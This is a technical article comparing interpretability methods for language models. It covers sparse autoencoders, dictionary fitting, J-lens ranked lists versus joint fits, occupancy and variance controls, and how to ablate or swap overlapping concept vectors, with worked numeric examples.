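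In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 artificial concepts, SAEs and DL-FISTA also performed similarly, but both scored far below what was possible with the true dictionary. Perhaps no method could have learned that dictionary from the data. Similar scores could also mean that two methods share a weakness, or that the benchmark doesn't detect the difference between them.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary without most of the training an SAE needs. They go through a set of activations and decompose each one by matching pursuit over the activations already in the dictionary. If the error exceeds a chosen threshold, they add the new activation to the dictionary, scaled to length 1 and labelled with its prompt and token. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train an SAE. On GPT-2 small,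 building a dictionary took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Because the method needs so little time and data, they could build dictionaries for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

On two Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did much worse than the available SAEs. ITDA's labels are convenient but can mislead. One vector for the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a label pointing to the token *a*, but it was used most on inputs about helping students with homework, the topic of the stored prompt.

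A stored activation is usually a mixture of concepts, and matching pursuit can't separate concepts that always appear together in the dictionary. Suppose ITDA first stores the activation 3 dog + 1 rain. This vector can reconstruct an activation of 3 dog with a squared error of only 0.9. If ITDA's error threshold is higher, it won't store a separate dog vector, and every activation about dogs will seem to include some rain.

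### A perfect reconstruction from many different dictionaries

Even an SAE that reconstructs its training data perfectly may not have found the only dictionary that can do so. Delisle and Tan show this for an activation that varies along only one direction, such as (*s*, 0, 0), where *s* is any positive number. An SAE can reconstruct it with the single vector (1, 0, 0) and a coefficient of *s*. It can also use (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), each with a coefficient of 0.625*s*, because the second coordinates cancel. Any other pair tilted to opposite sides by the same angle also works, as long as that angle is below 90 degrees. If a TopK SAE can use at least two vectors, infinitely many dictionaries therefore give zero error, and its training objective is equal for all of them.

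The activations of many language models come close to this case. They have extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active vectors per activation several times on each model, from different random starting points. They ranked the vectors by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each vector's coefficient to zero. A vector counted as matched if its cosine similarity with a vector from another run was at least 0.7. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important vectors had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 vectors chosen at random.

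Most of these important vectors were partly aligned with the dominant direction and formed groups whose sideways parts cancelled, like the tilted pair above. Removing one vector leaves the others' sideways parts uncancelled. In the example, removing the first vector leaves (0.5*s*, −0.375*s*, 0), which has a second component that the original activation didn't have. In four models, removing only the sideways part of a vector's contribution did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. A vector can therefore seem important because it cancels the sideways parts of other vectors, even if it doesn't represent an important concept.

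The tilted pair has a total coefficient of 1.25*s*, while the aligned vector needs only *s*, so an L1 penalty should favour the aligned vector. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the proportion of the top 50 vectors shared between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active vectors changed by less than 1%. So two dictionaries with nearly the same error can differ greatly in how many of their important vectors another training run would find.

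Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the activation before passing it to the SAE, then add it back afterwards. In the models with the problem, this raised sharing among the top 50 vectors from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the most important vectors were unstable, but much of the ordinary variation between runs has other causes.

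They also make the usual measure of reconstruction misleading. If one direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the reported error is the error on everything else multiplied by 1 − *w*. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

### Inputs unlike the training data

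An SAE encoder learns to cancel leakage between concepts that occur together in its training data, but may do worse on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with three concepts in two dimensions, where the training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even an SAE trained with the true coefficients failed on the missing combination, while a sparse fit to each activation recovered all three concepts up to their scale.

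Steering vectors are a more extreme case. Researchers add them to an activation to change the model's behaviour, and often construct them by subtracting one average activation from another. A vector that steers from dogs to rain might be rain − dog = (−1, 0, 1). An SAE encoder can recover the rain coefficient, but ReLU removes the negative dog coefficient, which accounts for half of the vector's squared length. That negative coefficient is easy to interpret, since the vector is meant to reduce the amount of dog. A nonnegative joint fit would also exclude it, but a fit that allows both signs could recover both coefficients.

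The encoder's offset, b, causes a second problem. Subtracting b makes sense for ordinary activations, which tend to cluster around it, but a steering vector is the difference between two averages, so b has already cancelled out. If the steering vector is short compared with b, subtracting b leaves something close to −b, and the encoder's output will mostly reflect −b. Costa and colleagues found that all four of the one-pass SAEs they trained on handwritten digits had learned a vector closely resembling −b. Such an SAE could mark this vector as active for almost any short input, even one that is all zeros.

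Adding the offset back before encoding helps, but the learned biases and thresholds are still tuned to concepts at their usual strengths. Halving a steering vector's length may therefore remove some concepts from the list, even though its direction is unchanged. Top-k projection and orthogonal matching pursuit avoid this problem when *k* is fixed, because halving the input halves every score and so doesn't change which concepts they choose. In 2024, Mayne and colleagues identified unfamiliar inputs and negative projections as reasons why SAEs give misleading decompositions of steering vectors.

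It is safer to run the encoder on the individual activations behind the two averages, average the coefficients within each group, and then subtract one average from the other. The encoder then receives inputs like those it was trained on, and the difference can be negative. The result still contains the encoder's usual errors.

### Does a better fit give better concepts?

The most direct test would be to keep an SAE's dictionary fixed, improve the fit, and check whether the reported concepts also improve. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with artificial data, and recovery hardly changed. When O'Neill and colleagues moved to a real language model, they compared three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 concept vectors. They trained a separate dictionary with each method, so their results can't isolate the effect of the fit.

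| Method | Reconstruction error | Active vectors | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Separate fit for each activation | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

For the last column, GPT-4o described each of 500 randomly chosen vectors, and a second copy used each description to predict which new examples would activate the vector. The encoder with a hidden layer had both the lowest error and the best descriptions. This contradicts the worry that a more complex encoder must produce less interpretable concepts, but it doesn't show that the lower error made the descriptions better. The separate fit used about half as many vectors as the SAE, with a somewhat larger error and similar descriptions. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the separate fit for an experiment of this size, so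 it may be possible to do better.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods by how well a simple classifier could label texts using each method's coefficients. On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the original activations, and it was more accurate than the SAE on all eight datasets. On the smaller Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA reached 92.4%, while the SAE and the original activations both reached 92.2%. Since the classifier did almost as well with no decomposition, its accuracy is weak evidence about whether the individual concepts are right.

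Delisle and Tan's results are also mixed. Removing the dominant direction reduced the error on the rest of the activation in every model where they compared results with and without this step. After the removal, automatic descriptions of the most important vectors predicted their activity better on GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but worse on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average classifier accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

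So a lower reconstruction error is at best weak evidence for better concepts. It is more convincing when the comparison excludes any dominant direction, uses the same number of active vectors, and comes with a separate test of what the vectors represent.

Researchers also disagree about whether a more powerful fit is desirable. Bricken and colleagues, who applied SAEs to language models in 2023, were concerned that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover concepts that the model itself can't access, as quoted by Stanford AI Lab. A one-pass encoder resembles a single layer of a neural network, so later parts of the model could plausibly access the concepts it finds. O'Neill and colleagues consider limiting the encoder to one pass too restrictive, because the model produces the activations through many rounds of computation.

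A component that takes one inner product can't carry out a joint fit, but several layers together might approximate one. A concept that only a joint fit can find may therefore still affect the model's behaviour. It would be better to test this by changing the concept's coefficient and seeing how the output responds than to rule the concept out because the encoder was too complex.

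## What do the two methods show inside a large language model?

Ranked lists and joint fits are easier to compare inside a full-size language model with J-lens vectors than with SAE vectors, because J-lens vectors already have names. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use both methods, with gradient pursuit and nonnegative coefficients for the joint fit. Most of their results are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sample 25 evenly spaced layers and number them on a scale from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through the model.

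### How often does a ranked list contain a known concept?

To test a ranked list, we need activations in which we already know one of the concepts. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that the model can only complete by working out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out *spider* before it can predict 8. The six sets of prompts cover multi-hop questions like this one, association, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. Every intermediate concept is a single token.

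For each prompt, the researchers chose one position and ranked the tokens there at every layer. Their measure, pass@k, is the fraction of intermediate concepts that reach the top *k* in at least one layer. They scored each method by the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of *k*, scaled so that always ranking the right concept first gives a score of 1. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 10 counts as much as 10 to 100, so the score depends mostly on how often the concept ranks near the top.

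The J-lens scored higher than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, on all six sets. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, as if each direction had the same meaning at every layer. The tuned lens first applies a separate map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and association, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens did worse than both, and found almost nothing on association and poetry. At the positions tested in those two sets, the next token is only a period or a line break, so a method trained to predict the output is unlikely to rank the concept highly.

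The three lenses give different results on one multi-hop prompt whose answer is *red*. The J-lens list goes from *color* to *Mars* to *red* as the layers progress. The tuned lens ranks *red* first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens finds *Mars* and *red* in the later layers, but returns meaningless fragments below layer 58.

The J-lens did well at finding concepts in this test, but pass@k checks only whether one word is in the list. A list of ten near-synonyms that includes *spider* gets the same credit as a list of ten separate concepts that includes it. A method also gets credit if it finds the word at any layer, whereas someone inspecting an unfamiliar activation wouldn't know which layer to trust. The test covers only ranked lists, so we don't know whether a joint fit would find more or fewer of these concepts.

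Some failures come from the dictionary. In another 126 multi-hop prompts, the intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, and the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. The template lens, which has vectors for whole words, did about equally well at every length.

Other researchers have begun to check the ranked lists on open-weight models. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to Gemma-3-4b-pt, a model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". *Spiders* ranks first in layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifts to body parts such as *legs* and *claws*. With the logit lens, *spider* and *legs* appear only after layer 26. This single prompt shows that the method can work on another model, but not how reliably. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene,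 Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

### Is the joint fit less redundant?

In their description of methods, Gurnee and colleagues say that a joint fit is typically less redundant than a ranked list. They don't measure this there, in their comparison of lenses, or in their analysis of capacity. We could easily test it by comparing the mean cosines and variance inflation factors of the 25 top-ranked vectors with those of the 25 jointly fitted ones at the same positions.

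The ranked lists are redundant. When the model had to silently count the characters in a 40-character line, the list contained *forty* but also *39*, *41*, *43*, *fifty* and *thirty*. In another experiment, an AI agent audited transcripts by looking up the top 25 tokens at positions it chose. The researchers warned it that one idea can appear as many related words, and told it to look for the group of related words instead of one exact term.

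Part of this redundancy may come from how the J-lens works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that every J-lens vector is a mixture of the same set of perpendicular directions, each weighted by how strongly the averaged Jacobian amplifies it. If the Jacobian amplifies a few directions much more than the rest, the vectors of many tokens will lean toward those few. For example, two tokens might have the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the averaged Jacobian triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, their J-lens vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1). These have a cosine of 0.8, the same as dog and puppy, even though the two tokens may be unrelated.

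The joint fit can also return several vectors for one concept. Gurnee and colleagues used it to build a graph of how Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They fitted J-lens vectors at each layer and position, then traced how strongly each chosen vector influenced the ones chosen later. The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 appeared in the right order. But the researchers had to merge near-equivalent tokens from adjacent layers, and the group for 21 also contained *twent*, *26* and *29*.

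They attribute such near misses to the greedy fit. A concept's representation sharpens over several layers. While it is still forming, the fit can select a vector that merely correlates with it, and select the right one only a few layers later. A list that changes from *26* to *21* between layers therefore doesn't show that the model first calculated 26 and then changed it to 21. The fit could have selected *26* when the activation was already closer to 21 than to any other number but still matched the J-lens vector for *21* poorly. The graph also covers only a small part of the calculation, because most of the influence on the answer passed through the remainders.

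### Counting active vectors

A joint fit returns as many vectors as we ask for, so to count the active ones we need a rule for when to stop. Gurnee and colleagues' rule gives what they call the occupancy:

1. Take the activation at one position and layer.
2. Fit it with one J-lens vector, then two, then three and so on, with nonnegative coefficients, and record how much each extra vector improves the fit.
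3. Do the same with a control set containing an equal number of random directions.
4. Find where an extra J-lens vector starts to improve the fit less than an extra random direction does. The number of vectors at that point is the occupancy.

Occupancy is close to zero in the first third of the layers. It then rises to a median of about 25 and stays there through most of the remaining layers (roughly layers 38 to 92), though it varies considerably between contexts.

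To measure how much of the activation these vectors account for, the researchers set the number of vectors equal to the median occupancy at each of five layers in this range. The vectors never explained more than 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of control directions did. Elsewhere, the researchers describe 10% as the limit on the share of total variance, which is a different quantity. If the control directions explained 8%, for example, an excess of 10 percentage points would mean a total of 18%.

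The control is needed because a large dictionary can partly fit almost any activation. If an activation points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, a single direction chosen in advance explains 1/4,096 of its squared length on average, or about 0.024%. But fitting uses the best of all the candidates. With 100,000 random directions, the best one explains up to about (2 ln 100,000)/4,096, or 0.56%, which is 23 times as much. If each of 25 picks explained 0.56% of what remained after the earlier picks, together they would explain 1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁵, or roughly 13%.

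That figure is somewhat too high because the fit uses up the best candidates first. By the 25th pick, the gain is only about 0.3%, and the total is closer to the 8% given earlier for a list of this kind. Without a control, we could still easily mistake this 8% for 25 active concepts.

Several of the paper's other results lack such a control. Sums of up to 16 J-lens vectors explained a median of 6 to 7% of the variance of the "Tell me about" concept vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, 16 directions picked from 100,000 random ones would explain between 5 and 6%. The researchers also made a vector for each unstated intermediate concept in a set of multi-hop questions. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Sums of 25 J-lens vectors explained roughly 10 to 15% of these vectors' variance, compared with about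 8% by chance.

We can't tell from these numbers how far above chance the real fits are, because the chance level is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, and Claude's residual stream may have more than 4,096 dimensions. The best evidence that the fitted part is meaningful comes from interventions, where the fitted part affected the model's answers far more than the much larger remainder did.

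The control also determines how strong a concept must be to count. If the 25th random direction improves the fit by 0.3% of the activation's squared length, a J-lens vector perpendicular to the others needs a coefficient of at least √0.003, or about 5.5% of the activation's length. A vector that overlaps with one already in the fit needs a larger coefficient. For puppy, when dog is already there, the minimum is about 9%, because only 36% of puppy's squared length is perpendicular to dog. Occupancy can therefore miss weak concepts, especially ones that resemble a stronger concept.

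### Is a random set a fair control?

The researchers describe the control only as random directions, without explaining how they drew them. If the directions were independent, they would differ from J-lens vectors in at least two ways that have opposite effects on the results.

First, related tokens have similar vectors, so a J-lens dictionary contains fewer independent candidates than vectors. It should therefore fit noise less well than the control, which would end the count too early. Near-duplicates alone make little difference, because the gain expected by chance grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the 100,000 vectors were ten copies each of 10,000 directions, the expected gain from the best vector would fall from 0.56% to 0.45%. A component shared by all the vectors would matter more. We saw earlier that one model's unembedding vectors have an average cosine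 of at least 0.27. If J-lens vectors overlapped this much, the expected gain from the best one would fall by about a quarter.

Second, real activations tend to have a large component in common. J-lens vectors may lie partly along it, while random directions are almost always close to perpendicular to it. A single J-lens vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the common component could explain 9% of that component's squared length on any input. This would raise the share of variance explained even if the vector's token had nothing to do with the input. It would affect occupancy less, because one or two vectors could account for most of the gain.

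Elsewhere in the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues use controls that would help with both problems. They apply one random rotation to the whole set of J-lens vectors when testing which attention heads copy those vectors between positions. This preserves all the inner products between the vectors but breaks their relation to the model. In an analysis of SAE vectors, they compare against random directions with a matching covariance, meaning directions that vary most where the real ones do. The occupancy count would be much more convincing if it stayed near 25 both when measured against a rotated set and when measured against random directions matched to the covariance of the activations.

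The result for early layers is the hardest to interpret. In the first third of the model, the J-lens vectors lie in a small subspace of the residual stream, and they don't span most of the stream until around layer 38. The random directions used as a control span the whole space at every layer. The J-lens vectors could therefore do worse than the control in early layers even if the activations contained many concepts outside that subspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether early layers lack concepts the model could verbalize or whether the J-lens fails to read them.

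Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a reason to doubt the lens. They interpret it as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's present and future final-layer activations. That prediction would be exact if the remaining layers were linear. However, neither of the conditions they use, linearity or normally distributed activations, holds in practice. In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the error was largest in early layers and shrank toward the output. Ostrow and colleagues object to the comparison with linear prediction because real activations have heavy tails, though Yan and colleagues include a term for this in their error estimate.

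An experiment that doesn't depend on the J-lens suggests that something does change near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' vectors and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. So the model seems to settle on one interpretation at about the depth where occupancy rises. The early layers could still contain many concepts, though, since a smooth mixture of two countries also represents both.

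### What does the small share of variance mean?

The J-space could be important even if the 10% limit on its share of the variance is accurate. Ostrow and colleagues show that how strongly the averaged Jacobian transmits a direction is the product of three quantities, which are the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. None of these depends on how much real activations vary along the direction. They prove that a direction favoured by the averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. For example, a rarely active concept could have a large and consistent effect whenever it appears but contribute almost nothing to the total variance.

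Gurnee and colleagues also checked the size of the J-space without fitting activations. For each vector of an SAE, they calculated a score for every token and measured how concentrated the scores were on a few tokens. After they excluded vectors that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% of the SAE's vectors met their threshold for belonging to the J-space. Many of the others handle the mechanics of text. For example, one responds to the variable in a loop that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation. Such vectors help the model predict text, but its output rarely needs to mention what they represent.

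Some of the missing variance could belong to concepts that take more than one token to name. For the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers trained another model to propose short phrases, turned each phrase into a vector and fitted the vectors jointly with nonnegative coefficients. This explained 31% of the variance on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% limit, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to even out the variance across directions and trained the phrase-proposing model specifically to maximize the fit. But the result suggests that the limit comes partly from the choice of dictionary.

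### How many words can be present at once?

Gurnee and colleagues caution that occupancy counts vectors, and several vectors together may represent one broader concept. To get a measure of capacity more like a count of ideas, they gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words and ranked the tokens at each comma. They counted a word from the list as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer from 38 to 92.

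When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any comma. This number held steady as the list went on because older words dropped out. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet.

| What was counted | Method | Layers | Typical count |
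|---|---|---|---|
| Any J-lens vector | joint fit, compared with random directions | each layer separately | 25 |
| Words read, unrelated list | top 25 by rank | best of layers 38 to 92 | 6 |
| Words read, unrelated list | top 25 by rank | layer 79 only | 1 or 2 |
| All 80 words, related list | top 25 by rank | best of layers 38 to 92 | nearly 80 |

These counts measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Occupancy includes every token in the vocabulary, so word fragments, spelling variants, the likely next word and descriptions of the task can all add to it. The word-list test counts only the words on the list, and it combines layers. Of the 25 sampled layers, 14 lie between 38 and 92. Each has its own top 25, which gives list words 350 places to fill. At any one layer, no more than 25 of the 80 animals could count as present, however the model represented them.

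The unread words show that the model isn't simply remembering the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it focuses on the shared category and represents it with the J-lens vectors of the category's members. But leakage from one strong *animal* direction could produce the same result, and the ranked lists can't distinguish between these explanations. A joint fit at the same commas might distinguish between them by showing whether a few vectors can account for the animal component or many are needed.

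The list's contents also change faster when the category changes. After the model read eight animals and then one colour, colour words already dominated the list. With inputs made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed on the list throughout its block, then mostly disappeared within the first few words of the next block. Within a block, individual words stayed on the list long after the model had read them, so the old category disappears because a new one arrives rather than because time has passed. This is easier to explain if the model represents one category at a time than if it stores each word separately.

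The top 10 can still hold more than one topic. In a related experiment, the model copied a sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on two things. When these were two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and one was in the top 10 at a given token, the other was too in 46% of cases. The figure was 53% for the control, in which each instruction was given in a separate prompt. But when the model had to concentrate on a concept and solve an arithmetic problem, the two appeared together in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% for the control. Words for one topic can push words for another out of the top 10, but this can't fully explain the drop with arithmetic, since the two concepts were limited to the same ten places and hardly interfered with each other.

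Dehaene and colleagues compare these results with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the experiments, suspect that the figure of 25 is too high because several tokens can describe aspects of the same object or scene. They also suggest that the contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind". The word lists support the idea of redundant tokens better than that of a single state of mind, because about six unrelated words can be present across the layers at once.

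### What exactly is the J-space?

The variance measurements depend on the formal definition of the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues give in an appendix. The nonnegative combinations of any *k* J-lens vectors form a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the distance to that point measures how much of the activation lies outside the J-space.

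The formula in the appendix doesn't match this description. It replaces each cone with the linear span of the *k* vectors, which also includes combinations with negative coefficients, and finds the nearest point by perpendicular projection onto the span. In the example with dog, puppy, hound and rain, if *k* = 1, the activation (0, 0, −1) lies on the line through rain, so the formula gives a distance of 0. But the activation isn't a nonnegative multiple of any vector in the dictionary, and the nearest point in the cones is the origin, so the distance should be 1. The researchers' fits use nonnegative coefficients, which agrees with the description in words. The formula would give a larger J-space that includes some negative amounts.

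Both versions define a point, but neither determines a unique list of concepts, since 1 dog and 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound are the same point. The appendix also defines a distance between two J-spaces, based on how well each approximates the model's real activations. By this measure, two dictionaries can be close even if they share no vectors. We could therefore agree on how much of an activation lies in the J-space and still disagree about which concepts are active in it.

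## How should a concept be removed or swapped when vectors overlap?

A list of concepts may describe an activation well even if the model uses none of them. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the activation while the model is running, let the remaining layers continue from the changed vector, and see how the output changes. An ablation removes the concept, and a swap replaces it with another. If the output changes as we would expect from the concept's name, the model was probably using it. But changing the activation along one concept vector also changes the score of every vector that overlaps with it, so we can easily remove more or less than we intended.

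### Removing one concept

Suppose we want to remove dog from 2 dog + 1 puppy + 1 rain = (2.8, 0.6, 1). We can subtract dog's projection, which is its score of 2.8 times the dog vector, to get (0, 0.6, 1). Dog now scores zero, but this also removes most of puppy, whose score falls from 2.6 to 0.36. Alternatively, we can fit the concepts jointly and subtract dog's coefficient of 2 times the dog vector. This leaves 1 puppy + 1 rain = (0.8, 0.6, 1), which keeps puppy intact, but dog still scores 0.8 because the puppy vector overlaps with it.

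We should subtract the *dog* vector, scaled by its coefficient, to find out what the model would do if earlier layers hadn't written *dog*. If we want to know whether a later component depends on anything along the dog direction, we should remove the whole score, including the part that comes from other concepts.

We could also try to set one score to zero and hold all the others fixed. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) derives a formula for this from the Gram matrix G:

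x_new = x − sᵢDgᵢ

Here sᵢ is the concept's score, and gᵢ is column *i* of the pseudoinverse of G, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the vectors are linearly dependent. If the vectors are perpendicular, the formula subtracts the projection. If they overlap a lot, it can change the activation drastically. For x = (3, 0, 1) and a dictionary of dog, puppy and rain, removing puppy's score of 2.4 gives (3, −4, 1), which equals 8.33 dog − 6.67 puppy + 1 rain. The original activation contained no puppy, so the whole score was leakage from dog. To cancel that leakage without lowering dog's score, the formula has to subtract 6.67 puppy and add 5.33 dog. If the dictionary also includes hound, no edit can change puppy's score alone, because dog's score always equals 0.8 times puppy's plus 0.6 times hound's. The formula then lowers puppy's score only to 0.77.

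### Removing several concepts

The three highest-ranked concepts in x = (3, 0, 1) are dog, puppy and hound. The result of removing them depends on the method.

| Method | Result | Dog score | Puppy score | Hound score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract all three projections at once | (−3, 0, 1) | −3 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Remove puppy, then dog | (0, −1.44, 1) | 0 | −0.86 | 1.15 |
| Remove dog, then puppy | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
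| Project out the span of all three | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting all three projections at once reverses the dog component. The projections add up to (6, 0, 0), twice as much dog as the activation contains, because each one includes the same component. Along an axis with Gram eigenvalue λ, the subtraction multiplies the activation's component by 1 − λ. For the three dog words, the eigenvalue along dog is 2, so the dog component changes from 3 to −3. For ten vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.27, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.27 ≈ 3.4, so subtraction would reverse their shared component and make it 2.4 times as large.

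Removing the concepts one after the other avoids counting the same component twice, but the order matters. If we remove puppy first, we also subtract something that came from dog, which leaves (1.08, −1.44, 1). Removing dog then sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives puppy a negative score again. Repeating both steps would eventually fix this, since each further round shrinks the second coordinate, which starts at −1.44, by 36%.

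Projecting out the span of the listed vectors removes everything that a weighted sum of them could produce. To do this, we replace the vectors with perpendicular ones that have the same span (the Gram-Schmidt procedure), then subtract the activation's projection onto each. The order of the vectors doesn't affect the result, which can't be longer than the original activation. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses this method to remove the *k* most active SAE encoder vectors, because an SAE may split one concept across several vectors.

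The disadvantage of projecting out the whole span is that this can also remove concepts that aren't on the list. Dog and puppy span a plane, so projecting them out also removes any part of the hound vector that lies in that plane. In thousands of dimensions, ten vectors span only a small part of the space, so most unrelated concepts lose little, but related ones may lose a lot.

Removing vectors together instead of one at a time can change which parts of them seem to matter most. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan studied, many important vectors had sideways parts that cancelled one another. When they removed these vectors one at a time, the sideways parts did most of the damage. When they removed the top 50 together in a Qwen model, the parts along the dominant direction did more, adding 4.43 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to the prediction loss, compared with 1.98 for the sideways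 parts. The two tests used different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but we would expect this change if the sideways parts mostly cancel.

### Swapping one concept for another

To swap two concepts, we need to know how much of each is present. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute the coordinates c = V⁺x, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. This is a least-squares fit with only two vectors. They then exchange the two coordinates and add the difference back to the activation:

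x_new = x + V(c_swapped − c)

The dog and puppy coordinates of x = (3, 0, 1) are (3, 0). Swapping them replaces 3 dog with 3 puppy and gives (2.4, 1.8, 1). The rain component doesn't change because rain is perpendicular to both vectors.

Suppose we had exchanged the projection scores, 3 and 2.4, instead. We would have subtracted only 0.6 dog and added 0.6 puppy, giving (2.88, 0.36, 1). Dog would still outscore puppy by 2.88 to 2.52. For two unit vectors with inner product *g*, the difference between their scores is 1 − *g* times the difference between their coordinates. Here *g* is 0.8, so the swap has only a fifth of the intended strength. We might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, a mistake that is most likely when the two concepts are similar.

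If the two vectors have equal lengths, the pseudoinverse swap is a mirror reflection that exchanges them, so it preserves the activation's length and exchanges the two projection scores. However, the swap attributes everything in the plane of dog and puppy to those two concepts. The activation 3 hound + 1 rain = (1.8, −2.4, 1) contains neither concept, but its coordinates are 5 for dog and −4 for puppy. The swap turns it into (0, 3, 1), and hound's score falls from 3 to −2.4. A joint fit with the whole dictionary would have identified hound, so the swap would have left it unchanged. It is therefore important to check that the original concept is present before swapping it.

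Gurnee and colleagues first confirmed that the concept appeared in the J-lens list, then swapped it at every token position. In the question about the animal that spins webs, replacing *spider* with *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

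Overlap could also explain these results: if the *spider* vector overlaps with the one for *8*, and *ant* with *6*, the swap could be changing the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. We wouldn't expect this if it worked only through the answer's vector.

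A failed swap is harder to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers used the same kind of swap with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as the capital or language of a country. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. (In our example, doubling would leave −3 dog + 6 puppy, which is more than a replacement.) At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none for numbers, where the activation's cosine with the original concept's vector was lowest. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors, and the failed swaps don't show which explanation is right.

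### Which part of a concept vector affects the output?

A joint fit can also split a concept vector into a fitted part and a remainder, which researchers can test separately. Gurnee and colleagues did this with their "Tell me about" vectors. The fitted part, a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, typically accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variance. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another item before it answered. A swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's top five outputs.

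| Swap along | Success rate |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Fitted part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers rescaled every change to the same length, so the fitted part's larger effect wasn't due to greater length. But the fitted part is normally much shorter than the remainder, so rescaling enlarged it nearly four times as much. The result therefore shows that the fitted direction has more effect per unit of length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its normal length.

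When they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout the model, the remainder's success rate fell to zero. They conclude that its small effect had passed through the J-space. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because J-lens vectors in the last layers are close to the unembedding vectors that score the output. Holding a word's coordinate fixed there would make it hard for the model to output the word, whatever route the information took.

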